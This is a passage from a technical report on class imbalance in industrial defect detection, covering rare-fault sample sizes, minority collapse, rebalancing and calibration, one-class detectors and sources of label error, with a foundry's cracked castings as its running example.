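| Carbon-fibre tape laying | 73,749 | 16% | 11,955 |

The production line has the smallest share of faults but about 200 times as many faulty examples as the machining data, so its data contains far more information about what a fault looks like. Comparing only the percentages would make the production line look like the harder problem.

Data can also be imbalanced between kinds of fault. Kong (2023), in *Learning class-imbalanced problems from the perspective of data intrinsic characteristics*, studied 12,456 records of steel surface defects in 25 classes, the largest with 2,012 records and the smallest with 39.

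Kong trained a decision tree, a simple model that classifies records using a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements. It classified only about 53% of the rare-class records correctly, even though Kong had first added artificial examples of those classes. A tree trained on the original records would probably have done worse. In Kong's tests on public data sets, the ratio between common and rare classes didn't predict accuracy on the rare ones well, because accuracy also depended on how easily the classes could be told apart.

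### Too few examples of faults

If 1% of all cracks run along the edge of a bolt hole, the chance that 100 cracked castings include none of these is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If there are ten kinds this rare, the foundry's data will lack between three and four of them on average. To have a 95% chance of including one particular kind, the foundry would need 299 cracked castings, which means photographing about 30,000 parts. Discarding 9,000 photographs of sound castings would raise the share of cracked ones from 1% to 10%, but it wouldn't add any new kinds of crack.

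Real defects of the same type can look very different. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) notes that scratches differ in length, width, direction, contrast and edge shape, and that early cracks can be barely visible against a normal surface. Missing examples can also be concentrated in one region of the data, for instance if a foundry has no cracked parts from its largest mould. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) compares this problem, called localised minority imbalance, with the ordinary kind, in which a class is rare everywhere.

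A small number of faults also makes every estimate about them uncertain. Suppose engineers want to know how much darker cracked castings are than sound ones. If the brightness of individual castings varies by σ in both groups, the uncertainty of the estimated difference is

σ · √(1/n_cracked + 1/n_sound).

With 100 cracked and 9,900 sound castings, this is 0.1005σ. Ten times as many sound castings would reduce it only to 0.1001σ, but 100 more cracked ones would reduce it to 0.071σ.

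*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports a simulation with samples of 200 to 2,000 observations. When half the observations were cases of the event, larger samples soon made a statistical test almost certain to detect a real relationship. When the share of cases shrank as the sample grew, the additional observations didn't help the test detect it.

The number of fault examples a model needs depends on what it has learned beforehand. Inspection models used to need thousands of images of good and defective products, according to *Beyond CLIP* (2026). Large image networks already trained for general use can work with 50 to 100 per class. Even 50 defects can be hard to find, since a factory with one defect in 10,000 parts must make half a million parts to collect that many. The researchers therefore tested newer models with as few as two reference images per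 class.

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) studies electric shavers made by Philips. The researchers had only 10 to 15 real training images for each kind of defect, so they added artificial ones. Their test set contained eight real images per kind, so one error changes the measured recall for that kind by 12.5 percentage points.

### Separating the ratio from the number

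Many experiments on imbalance start with a balanced data set and delete examples of one class. This lowers both the share and the number of rare examples, so the results can't show which of the two made the model worse. *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025), for example, reduces the rare class to as little as 1% of its original size.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) does the same with genetic data, up to a ratio of 100 to 1. As the ratio rose, recall fell sharply and precision increased. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern at a fixed threshold, because only the most obvious cases still score above 50%. But a model trained on fewer examples could also miss more cases, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

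*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tested the effect of imbalance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cutting 900 of the classes from 1,000 images each to 10 lowered the average AUROC from 99% to 90%, but it also left only about a tenth of the original training data. The study therefore compared sets of equal size with different distributions of images across classes. The distribution made a large difference, so the total number of images could not explain the whole loss. However, those sets also differed in how many images the smallest classes had, so the comparison does not separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few images of a class.

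*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) reports tests of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, with different class ratios and training set sizes. The ratio had very little effect when the training set was large. Performance suffered when there were very few training examples, and slightly when the imbalance was extreme.

Wheat and colleagues ran a larger experiment designed for industrial problems. They generated artificial measurements in which healthy examples form three clusters and faulty ones are spread over a shell around the centre. Because they knew the exact distributions, they could calculate how well the best possible detector would perform. With ten measurements per example, a detector that raised false alarms on 1% of healthy examples would miss at least 15% of faults, because the two groups overlap.

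They then trained 14 detectors on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty, and tested them on about 41,000 new examples. Six of the detectors learned only from healthy examples. The other eight also used the faulty ones, either directly or by combining a classifier with detectors trained only on healthy examples.

The next table shows the AUROC of three detectors on the problem with ten measurements. In both columns, 0.5% of the training examples are faulty. Each entry is the range that contained the AUROC in 95% of the simulations.

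| Detector | Learns from | 5 faults in 1,000 examples | 50 faults in 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN (distance to nearest healthy examples) | healthy only | 95.4–97.5 | 96.9–97.4 |
| XGB (a series of decision trees) | healthy and faulty | 47.7–74.4 | 92.3–95.0 |
| XGBOD (decision trees plus healthy-only detectors) | healthy and faulty | 87.0–96.3 | 96.7–98.1 |

XGB was sometimes no better than guessing with five faults but performed well with 50, although the ratio of faults to healthy examples was the same. To find out whether the extra faults or the extra healthy examples made the difference, Wheat and colleagues varied the two counts independently. For a given number of faults, adding healthy examples rarely made a statistically significant difference. At all three training set sizes (1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples), the healthy-only detectors were best with up to 30 faults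 and the combined detectors were best with 40 or more. The same kind of detector was therefore best for 50 faults in 1,000 examples and 50 in 10,000, despite a tenfold difference in the ratio.

This is good evidence that the number of faults determines how well a model can rank parts. The figure of 30 to 50 faults is less reliable as a rule for factories, because it comes from artificial data with at most ten measurements, whereas a photograph contains thousands. Wheat and colleagues also compared the best detector of each type in each simulation, but a factory would have to choose a detector before seeing the test results. AUROC also ignores the threshold, so a detector whose ranking is unaffected by the ratio can still miss most faults if the threshold is left at 50%.

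### How common examples dominate early training

Because training lowers the average loss, each example pulls the model towards its own label. With the usual loss, the pull on z, the number that the network turns into a score, is

score − y,

where y is 1 for a cracked casting and 0 for a sound one. A positive pull lowers z and a negative pull raises it. At the start of training all scores are near 0.5.

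| | Pull per sound casting | Pull per cracked casting | Total, 9,900 sound | Total, 100 cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +4,950 | −50 |
| All scores 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.99 | +99 | −99 |

At first, the sound castings have 99 times as much effect on the model's scores as the cracked ones, so the quickest way to lower the average loss is to lower every score, including those of cracked castings. The model therefore first learns to classify every casting as sound. The two effects balance once the average score is 1%, and after that the loss can fall further only if the model learns to distinguish cracked castings from sound ones. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* warns that some defect models never get past the first stage and predict that every part is normal.

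Training programs usually calculate each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set. If a batch has 64 photographs and 1% of castings are cracked, about 53% of batches contain no cracked castings. The model can learn only about sound castings from those steps.

It is unclear how much lasting harm the early stage does. In the calculation, it ends by itself if training continues long enough, and engineers could skip it by starting the network with scores near 1%. Harm is most likely if they stop training early, or if the network has by then built its features around differences among sound castings, such as alloy or shape.

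### Minority collapse

Training for longer can lead to a different problem when there are several rare classes. Beyond a certain imbalance, the network's representations of these classes merge, and it can no longer tell them apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) called this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*.

Suppose the foundry wants its model to sort castings into sound, cracked and porous (full of small gas holes). The last layer of such a network receives a list of features h for each photograph and stores a list of weights w for each class. To get a class's score, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The network then picks the class with the highest score. If training makes the weights for "cracked" and "porous" identical, both classes get the same score for every photograph, so the network cannot tell cracks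 from pores.

The cause is class imbalance combined with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that engineers add to prevent overfitting. The penalty limits how far apart the network can place its classes. Because the common classes contribute most of the average loss, training minimises the total by separating them, which leaves the rare classes close together. Fang and colleagues analysed this with a simplified model that keeps only the last layer and lets training set the features freely. They proved that the weights of the rare classes converge to one another as the imbalance grows without limit. When they solved the model numerically, the weights already coincided at a finite imbalance ratio.

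They then found the same effect in real image networks, although some of the conditions were extreme. One widely used type of network, trained on seven common and three rare classes, collapsed completely when each common class had 5,000 times as many images as each rare class in one image collection, and 3,000 times as many in another. Each rare class then had only one or two images.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out the exact condition for a similar simplified model. Suppose there are k_A common classes with n_A examples each and k_B rare classes with n_B examples each, with at least two classes in each group. The rare classes merge when

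n_A / n_B ≥ (1/k_A) · [1 / (λ · √n_B) − k_B],

where λ measures the strength of the penalties on the weights and features. In one experiment they used five common classes, five rare classes with 100 images each, and λ = 0.005. The formula gives (1/5) · (20 − 5) = 3, so the rare classes should merge once the common ones have 300 images each. An image network that Hong and Ling trained under these conditions did collapse at about that point.

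A ratio of 3 to 1 is very mild, but the penalty λ was large. With the much weaker penalties in Hong and Ling's other experiments, where λ is about 0.00003, the same formula gives a ratio of about 630 to 1. Minority collapse therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data. To match the theory, Hong and Ling also penalised the features directly, which ordinary training doesn't do, and they acknowledge that their model only partly explains real networks.

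They also proved that the effect of a fixed ratio fades as the data set grows, but only if engineers weaken the penalty in proportion to the number of examples. Otherwise, the formula gives a lower critical ratio for larger data sets, because the model sums the penalty on features over all examples but averages the loss. Even with a weaker penalty, improvement can be slow, since the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

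### Does minority collapse affect factory models?

A detector that only separates cracked from sound castings has one rare class, so there is no other rare class for it to merge with. A model that sorts several kinds of defect risks merging them, but Hong and Ling's condition for merging requires at least two common classes, and a factory usually has only one, the sound parts.

In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar examples similar features and different examples different ones. They proved that if one class is common and the others are equally rare, the features of the rare classes merge once the common class makes up about 93% of the data, and possibly earlier, because the figure is conservative. At the foundry, 99% of castings are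 sound, which is well above that figure. However, the proof describes the best possible solution for a network that can produce any features, and real training may not reach it.

Fang and colleagues also tested how imbalance affects accuracy on new images. They trained networks on five or six images from each rare class and either the same number or 1,000 times as many from each common class. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the common classes had more images, even though the rare images had not changed. On a set of clothing pictures with the 1,000-to-1 ratio, accuracy on the rare classes ranged from 5.5% to 34%, depending on the network and the number of common classes.

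This seems to contradict Wheat and colleagues, who found that extra healthy examples made little difference, but they measured how well a detector ranked parts. Fang and colleagues counted how often the correct class had the highest score, which depends on how common each class is. Their networks assigned many rare images to common classes, as Bayes' rule would predict for doubtful images. Minority collapse explains confusion between rare classes, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy it caused.

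Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that, with the best possible features, rare classes are as far apart as common ones if training averages the loss within each class before combining the classes, a form of rebalancing. This holds even for a class with a single example, but classes with no examples all have the same weights.

A model that separates its training classes well may still miss new faults, because one photograph of a crack may look little like the next. When training continues for long enough, a network tends to give all examples of a class nearly the same features. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if a class has fewer training examples than a certain threshold, the error on new examples of that class is lower when its features keep some spread.

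## Does rebalancing the data help?

Rebalancing gives a rare class more influence on training than its share of the examples would. A model trained on rebalanced data catches more faults at the usual threshold of 50%. But a model trained on the original data usually catches as many once engineers lower its threshold, and its scores can still serve as probabilities. The case for rebalancing is stronger for deep networks with several rare classes. If the data lacks some kinds of fault, engineers have to create artificial examples or use a detector that learns only from fault-free parts.

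### The remedies and what they can repair

The foundry's model can miss cracks because a 50% threshold passes doubtful castings, because most of the training examples are sound castings, or because the training data lacks some kinds of crack. Few remedies help with all three problems.

| Remedy | What engineers do | Corrects the threshold | Balances training | Adds kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
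| Threshold moving | Flag parts at a lower score | Yes | No | No |
| Loss weighting | Multiply the loss of each faulty example | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duplication | Repeat faulty examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undersampling | Discard sound examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| SMOTE | Create examples between similar faults | Yes | Yes | Only blends of known ones |
| Logit adjustment | Correct each class's score for how common the class is | Yes | Only if applied during training | No |
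| Synthetic defects | Draw or paste defects onto sound parts | Yes | Yes | If realistic |
| One-class detection | Train on sound parts only | Needs its own threshold | Not needed | Not needed |

A loss weight of 99 for each cracked casting gives the 100 cracked ones as much total weight as the 9,900 sound ones, so the two groups' pulls on the scores cancel out from the first training step. Using each cracked photograph 99 times has the same effect on the average loss and also puts cracks into nearly every small batch. With weights alone, about half of the batches of 64 photographs would contain no cracks, and in the others one or two cracked photographs would outweigh all the rest.

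Discarding 9,800 sound photographs also balances the classes, but leaves only 200 to learn from. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found that discarding common examples often lowered the AUROC, especially when the rare class was small and each example had many measurements. Wheat and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra healthy examples rarely improved the ranking of parts.

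SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which dates from 2002, creates new faulty examples between existing ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give its rule as

x_new = xᵢ + λ · (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a faulty example, xⱼ is one of its five nearest neighbours among the faulty examples, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose two cracked castings have streaks 10 mm and 14 mm long, with darkness values of 3 and 4. If λ is 0.25, the new example has a streak 11 mm long with a darkness of 3.25. Every new example lies on a line between two known ones, so SMOTE can't produce a crack along a bolt hole if the data contains none. It also suits tables of measurements better than photographs, because a blend of two photographs shows two faint cracks instead of one plausible crack.

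### Training on equal numbers

The odds that a casting from the foundry is cracked are 1 to 99. The faint line multiplies those odds by 20, so the casting with the line has a 17% chance of being cracked. If half the castings in the training set are cracked, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a model that fits the data gives the photograph of the same casting a score of 20/21, or about 95%.

Engineers can undo this if they know both base rates:

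true odds = model's odds × (odds of a fault in use) / (odds of a fault in training).

Here the odds are 20 × (1/99) / 1 ≈ 0.20, which is again a probability of 17%. If a worn mould raises the share of cracked castings to 5%, the multiplier becomes 1/19 and the same photograph has about a 51% chance of showing a crack.

Balancing also sets a cost ratio, perhaps without anyone choosing it. At a 50% threshold, the balanced model flags any casting whose true odds of a crack exceed 1 to 99, which is the right rule only if a missed crack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

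A test set with equal classes can make a detector look much better than it is. A model that flags 95% of cracked castings and 5% of sound ones has a precision of 95% on a test set with 5,000 of each, because it flags 4,750 cracked castings and 250 sound ones. In an ordinary run of 10,000 castings, of which 100 are cracked, it flags 95 cracked castings and 495 sound ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are right. The detector may still be useful, because an inspector who rechecks those 590 castings will find 95 of the 100 cracked ones. But someone who expected a precision of 95% would have planned for far fewer inspections. Intharah and colleagues read 110 published applications of SMOTE and similar methods and found that 46 reported results on test data that had also been rebalanced.

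### Calibration and its repair

A model is calibrated if its scores match what happens, so that, for example, about 17% of the castings it scores at 17% are cracked. A foundry needs calibrated scores to weigh the cost of a missed crack against the cost of a recheck. Most of the evidence on how rebalancing affects calibration comes from medicine, where doctors use such scores to decide on treatment.

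van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 settings, with 2,000 runs each, for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements. When 1% of cases had the condition, balancing the classes typically made the logarithm of the predicted odds too high by 4.5 or more. The casting example predicts this figure, since the odds are wrong by a factor of 99 and ln 99 is about 4.6. Models trained on the original data were typically off by no more than 0.05, and their median AUROC was never lower than that of the balanced models. In nearly all settings, adjusting a single constant on the original, unbalanced data removed the error.

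They also used the records of 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about a fifth of them malignant. With the original data and a 50% threshold, the models detected only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of training cases that were malignant, raised recall to between 69% and 75%, the same level that balancing achieved.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. Duplication, undersampling and SMOTE all lowered the AUROC, by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, and made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

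The damage can be much smaller in models that combine many decision trees. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency on five data sets. The gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with loss weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.064 with duplication. Some of these trees keep dividing the data until each group contains only one class, and such a group predicts 0 or 1 no matter how often its examples are repeated. This probably explains much of the difference from logistic regression.

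Undersampling raised the gap to 0.186. On a data set with 34 rare cases among 2,417, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because a balanced random sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of too little data from that of a wrong base rate. A model that learned nothing from a balanced set would score every case near 50%, which would give a gap of about 0.49 when only 1.4% of cases belong to the rare class.

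The odds formula corrects the scores if rebalancing changed only how common each class is. Liu found that it fails after SMOTE, because the interpolated examples also change what the rare class looks like. Engineers can instead learn a correction from examples they kept out of training and did not rebalance. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies, reduced the gap for the SMOTE models to 0.021. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, reduced it to 0.025.

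The repair used up 30% of the training data, and the AUROC fell from 86.7% to about 85%, slightly below the level without rebalancing. Liu did not apply the same repair to the models trained on the original data, so the experiment doesn't show that SMOTE followed by repair is better than repair alone. The foundry would have to give up about 30 of its 100 cracked castings for this repair.

### Strong models and tuned thresholds

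Rebalancing could still be worthwhile if it improved a model's ability to tell faults from sound parts. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested this in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* with seven kinds of classifier on 73 tabular datasets. They chose thresholds and other settings on validation data that they had not rebalanced. The table gives the average F1 score for four of the classifiers. XGBoost and CatBoost, which build long series of decision trees, were the strongest of the seven.

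| Classifier | Original data, 50% threshold | Original data, tuned threshold | SMOTE, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |
| Single decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |

For the two strong models, a tuned threshold did as well as SMOTE and required training the model only once. SMOTE helped the neural network far more than a new threshold did, and raised its AUROC from 67% to 80%, still well below the 89% that CatBoost reached without rebalancing. Elor and Averbuch-Elor therefore recommend rebalancing when engineers have to use a weak model, or when an older system doesn't let them change the threshold. For a strong model with a fixed threshold, plain duplication did as well as SMOTE.

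Earlier results were more favourable. In György Kovács's 2019 benchmark, as summarised by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of every classifier, and a decision tree's rose from 81.2% to 88.1%. But the benchmark tested only weaker models and did not tune their thresholds. Papers that propose new versions of SMOTE are also poor evidence. Of 69 papers that introduced a method for imbalanced data, 68 reported that their own method was the best.

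Intharah and colleagues also ran their own tests. SMOTE beat the original data in 83.5% of comparisons on G-mean, which combines the recall on both classes at a fixed threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUROC. A method that mostly moves the threshold would produce this pattern. With two strong tree-based models, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE even on G-mean. SMOTE also lowered the AUROC of TabPFN-3.5, a recent network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, by a median of 1.7 percentage points.

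For tables of measurements, the foundry should start with a strong model, the original data and a tuned threshold. These results are weaker evidence about photographs.

### Logit adjustment

A network that sorts castings into several classes has no single threshold to lower, because it picks the class with the highest score. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues published in 2021, corrects each class's result separately. The network picks the class y with the largest

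z_y − log π_y,

where z_y is the network's result for class y before it becomes a probability (the "logit") and π_y is that class's share of the training data. This amounts to dividing each probability by how common the class is.

Suppose 99% of training castings are sound, 0.9% are cracked and 0.1% are porous, and the network assigns these classes probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% for a photograph. Dividing each probability by the class's share of the training data gives about 0.9, 6.7 and 40, so the prediction changes from "sound" to "porous". With only two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold for predicting a class from 50% to that class's share of the training data.

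*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the formula from Bayes' rule, with the goal of minimising the average of the classes' error rates. Under that goal, a mistake on a porous casting counts 990 times as much as a mistake on a sound one. If the ratio of the two mistakes' real costs to the foundry is different, the foundry should use that ratio instead.

Engineers can also build the correction into training by adding log π_y to each class's output when calculating the loss and leaving it out when the network is in use. If the network's outputs start out equal for every class, its predicted probabilities in training then start at the base rates, so sound castings do not dominate the first steps. Li and colleagues proved that averaging the loss class by class keeps rare classes apart, but they have not been able to prove the same for logit adjustment.

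*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the formula assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. This assumption is less likely to hold for a class with only a handful of examples, because new examples can differ greatly from the few the network has learned.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows both the benefit and the risk of re-sampling. It tested a deep network on photographs in 100 classes, with 100 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. All three versions in the table also used the paper's method of altering the training images.

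| Correction | Accuracy, all classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of classes | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

Logit adjustment gained eight points on the rare classes and lost two on the common ones. Using both methods corrected for the imbalance twice, and the common classes lost another 14 points.

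The timing of rebalancing can matter as much as the method. Intharah and colleagues cite research on deep networks in which rebalancing late in training, or only for the last layer, worked better than rebalancing from the start. The network apparently learns better features from the full, unbalanced data, and the correction is needed mainly in its final decision.

### Pasted and generated defects

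With photographs, rebalancing can add some variety to the data. In *Dynamic Label Injection for Imbalanced Industrial Defect Segmentation*, Caruso, Pelosin and colleagues (2024) cut real defects out of photographs of magnetic tiles, rotated or shifted them, and pasted them onto photographs of defect-free tiles until each training batch had equal numbers of every type of defect. The data set has 952 defect-free tiles and 392 defective ones, with 32 to 115 examples of each of five types of defect.

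They measured how far the areas a network marked as defective overlapped the true defects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over three networks, pasting raised the overlap from 0.754 to 0.800, loss weights left it almost unchanged at 0.755, and a loss that emphasises difficult examples lowered it to 0.689. Pasting changes both the balance and the variety of the images. Since weighting alone had almost no effect, the new combinations of defect and background are the likelier cause of the gain. This is good evidence that rebalancing can help a deep network, although it comes from a single product.

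Generated defects are less reliable because they may not look like real ones. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues studied reusable boxes that get worn and discoloured in normal service in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026). They made artificial defects by filling irregular patches of the photographs with other textures. A classifier trained on non-defective boxes and these artificial defects reached an AUROC of only 70% on real defects. With a tenth of the real training defects, it reached 88%.

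The same approach had seemed to work on the textures in MVTec AD, the standard benchmark, where artificial defects alone gave 99.5%. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that artificial defects resemble real ones more closely on those textures than on the boxes. They measured the angle between the changes that artificial and real defects made to an image's features, where 0° means the same change and 90° an unrelated one. The angle was 42° for the benchmark textures and 73° for the boxes. Two halves of the real box defects differed by only 23°.

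Artificial defects did much better in methods that learn what sound parts look like. Without using any real defects, three such methods reached between 87% and 90% on the boxes. They use artificial defects only to learn to distinguish normal from abnormal, and for that purpose the defects apparently only have to differ from sound parts. Artificial defects that matched the size of real ones gave no advantage, and they made one of the three methods fail, with an AUROC of 42%, because the defective areas were too small.

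### Learning from sound parts only

One-class anomaly detection needs no examples of defects, although a new lamp or camera can cause false alarms. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* uses such a detector to decide whether a shaver part has any defect, partly because the detector's decision depends less on how well the few available defects represent other defects.

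Baitieva and colleagues at Valeo and Intel tested two supervised models, DRA and DevNet, which learn from real defects as well as normal samples. The table compares their AUROC on real production defects with that of the one-class detector PatchCore.

| Data set | Defective images in training | DRA | DevNet | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIADUCT (12 products) | 20 | 85.1% | 77.0% | 86.5% |
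| SensumSODF (pills) | 50 | 87.8% | 86.6% | 93.2% |
| VAD (one product, over 20 kinds of defect) | 1,000 | 88.6% | 89.0% | 88.0% |

Even with 1,000 defective images, the supervised models led by only about one point. Their advantage was no clearer on the share of sound parts that a system can clear while missing 2% of defective ones. On VAD, the supervised model DRA cleared 21.3% and the one-class detector PatchCore 16.5%, but MMR, also a one-class detector, cleared 27.6%.

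Baitieva and colleagues suggest that some supervised models do poorly because they supplement the real defects with artificial ones that may not resemble the defects in the test. They also suspect that researchers have tuned the models' design to MVTec AD. The results on the load carriers make the first explanation plausible. But DRA also used a smaller image network than PatchCore, which could partly explain why it did worse. The team left out other supervised models because it could not reproduce their published results. The experiment is therefore fair evidence against these two models but weaker evidence against training on real defects in general.

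In the study of load carriers, an ordinary classifier trained on a tenth of the real defects beat the one-class methods on two of the four types of box, matched them on one and did worse on the other. In Wheat and colleagues' simulations, the better approach changed at 30 to 50 faults. With photographs, that number evidently depends on the product and the model, so a factory should keep some real defects for testing and compare both approaches.

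### When an unrepresentative training set is sound

Rebalancing deliberately makes the training set unrepresentative. Whatever the answer to the wider dispute over which data sets must be representative, this is acceptable for training as long as engineers correct for it afterwards. If they only duplicated, discarded or weighted examples, they can correct the scores using the odds formula and the base rate of faults in operation. SMOTE and synthetic defects also change what the faulty class looks like, so engineers who use them need to recalibrate the scores on real examples.

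Engineers also have to split the data into training and test sets before they rebalance it. Otherwise a copy of a test casting, or a blend made from one, can end up in the training set and inflate the test result. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They cite a review of research on predicting premature birth, in which more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect scores. Those scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first.

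The test set doesn't need the natural class mix, because engineers can measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately and calculate precision from the base rate. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. For the detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision would be about 9% at a base rate of 0.5% and about 28% at a base rate of 2%.

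## How do wrong measurements and labels get into the data?

Errors enter a training set through the inputs, when equipment distorts or misplaces a measurement, and through the labels, when the recorded answer differs from the true one. Rebalancing the classes corrects neither kind of error, and duplicating a mislabelled photograph to do so repeats the mistake. Many industrial labels come from records that companies keep for other purposes, such as planning repairs. These records can be good enough for those purposes but still give wrong labels.

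### Faulty measurements

Some acquisition errors are obvious, such as a dead sensor that reports zero. A thermometer that drifts upwards by one degree a month is harder to notice because every reading looks plausible. In photographs, too much light turns bright areas pure white, and heavy compression discards fine detail. Either can erase a hairline crack, so the photograph of a part correctly labelled "cracked" may show no crack.

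Engineers often delete damaged recordings, but a filter that is too strict could also remove evidence of faults. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, collected sensor data from 71,451 airline flights to study faults in the bleed air system, which supplies compressed air from the engines to other parts of an aircraft. They removed flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor data. But two of the nine fault scenarios are faults in a sensing line, so a strange reading can be a symptom of the fault that the model should find.

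A sensor that works correctly can also give misleading data if its readings no longer mean what engineers assume. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis et al., 2023) describes a train manufacturer that wanted to predict engine wear from metal particles in the oil. In one train the particles sometimes decreased, although wear should only add to them. An employee who travelled with the train found that the engine leaked and staff kept topping up the oil, which diluted the particles. For example, if the oil contains 10 mg of metal per litre and staff replace a leaked quarter of it with clean oil, the concentration falls to 7.5 mg per litre and the engine appears less worn than it is.

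Merging data from incompatible sources causes similar errors. In another of their cases, two food manufacturers combined product records that used different names for the same thing and contained some entries that only one company collected. A foundry that merged temperature records from two plants could find 700 °C in one and 1,292 °F in the other for the same molten metal. Without the units, a model would treat them as very different conditions. These cases are illustrations from industrial practice, so they show how errors arise but not how common those errors are.

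### Correct labels in the wrong place

A correct label can become wrong when software attaches it to the wrong input. Suppose the foundry's castings pass the camera every two seconds, and a program uses timestamps to match each photograph with the inspector's verdict. If the camera's clock is two seconds off, every photograph gets the verdict on a neighbouring casting.

Labels can be wrong even when the inspector makes no mistakes, for example when each label is attached to the photograph of the next casting. If 100 of 10,000 castings are cracked, and the casting next to a cracked one is nearly always sound, about 99 of the 100 "cracked" labels end up on photographs of sound castings, and about 99 photographs of cracked castings are labelled "sound". About 2% of all labels are wrong, but only about one of the 100 cracked castings is labelled correctly.

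Labels can also lose their connection to individual parts. Brintrup and colleagues describe a maker of metal car parts that wanted to predict the final dimensions of its products from earlier production steps. It measured five parts from each batch of 1,000 at every step. Because it could not track individual parts, it measured different ones each time and could not link early measurements to final results. The company gave up on labels and trained an anomaly detector instead.

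Wrong dates can create a false pattern in the data. In one company's delivery records, goods due on Fridays appeared to arrive three days late. The goods were on time, but the warehouse had fewer workers on Fridays and often did not log deliveries until Monday. A model trained on these records would have rated suppliers that delivered on Fridays as unreliable.

### Human inspectors

Inspectors supply many of the labels in factory data, and they both miss defects and reject acceptable parts. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors checked 140 parts used in nuclear weapons for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the acceptable ones.

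Inspectors with those error rates would label 85 of the foundry's 100 cracked castings correctly, but would also label 3,465 of its 9,900 sound castings as cracked. Only 2.4% of the "cracked" labels would be right. According to See, inspectors don't typically reject so many good parts, so this example is extreme.

Inspectors can judge the same parts differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a test in which twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. As part of one task, eleven of them checked 98 tie-clips, small structural parts inside the fuselage. An eddy-current test, which detects cracks electrically, found cracks in 24 of the clips. The inspectors identified between 12 and 21 of these and flagged between 1 and 12 of the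 other 74. On average, they missed 30% of the cracked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest.

The inspectors searched the test panels for cracks growing from beneath rivet heads, and short cracks were much harder to find than long ones. Eleven inspectors reached a 90% detection rate at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches (4 to 9 mm), while the twelfth reached it only at 0.91 inches (23 mm). An inspector who did well on the panels did not necessarily do well on the tie-clips, so a company's best inspector on one task may not produce the best labels for another.

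Video recordings of the panel inspections showed that most inspectors had more trouble finding possible cracks than judging them. They located only 44% to 69% of the visible signs of cracks, and several then judged nearly all of those correctly. Many cracks would therefore be labelled "sound" without anyone having considered them.

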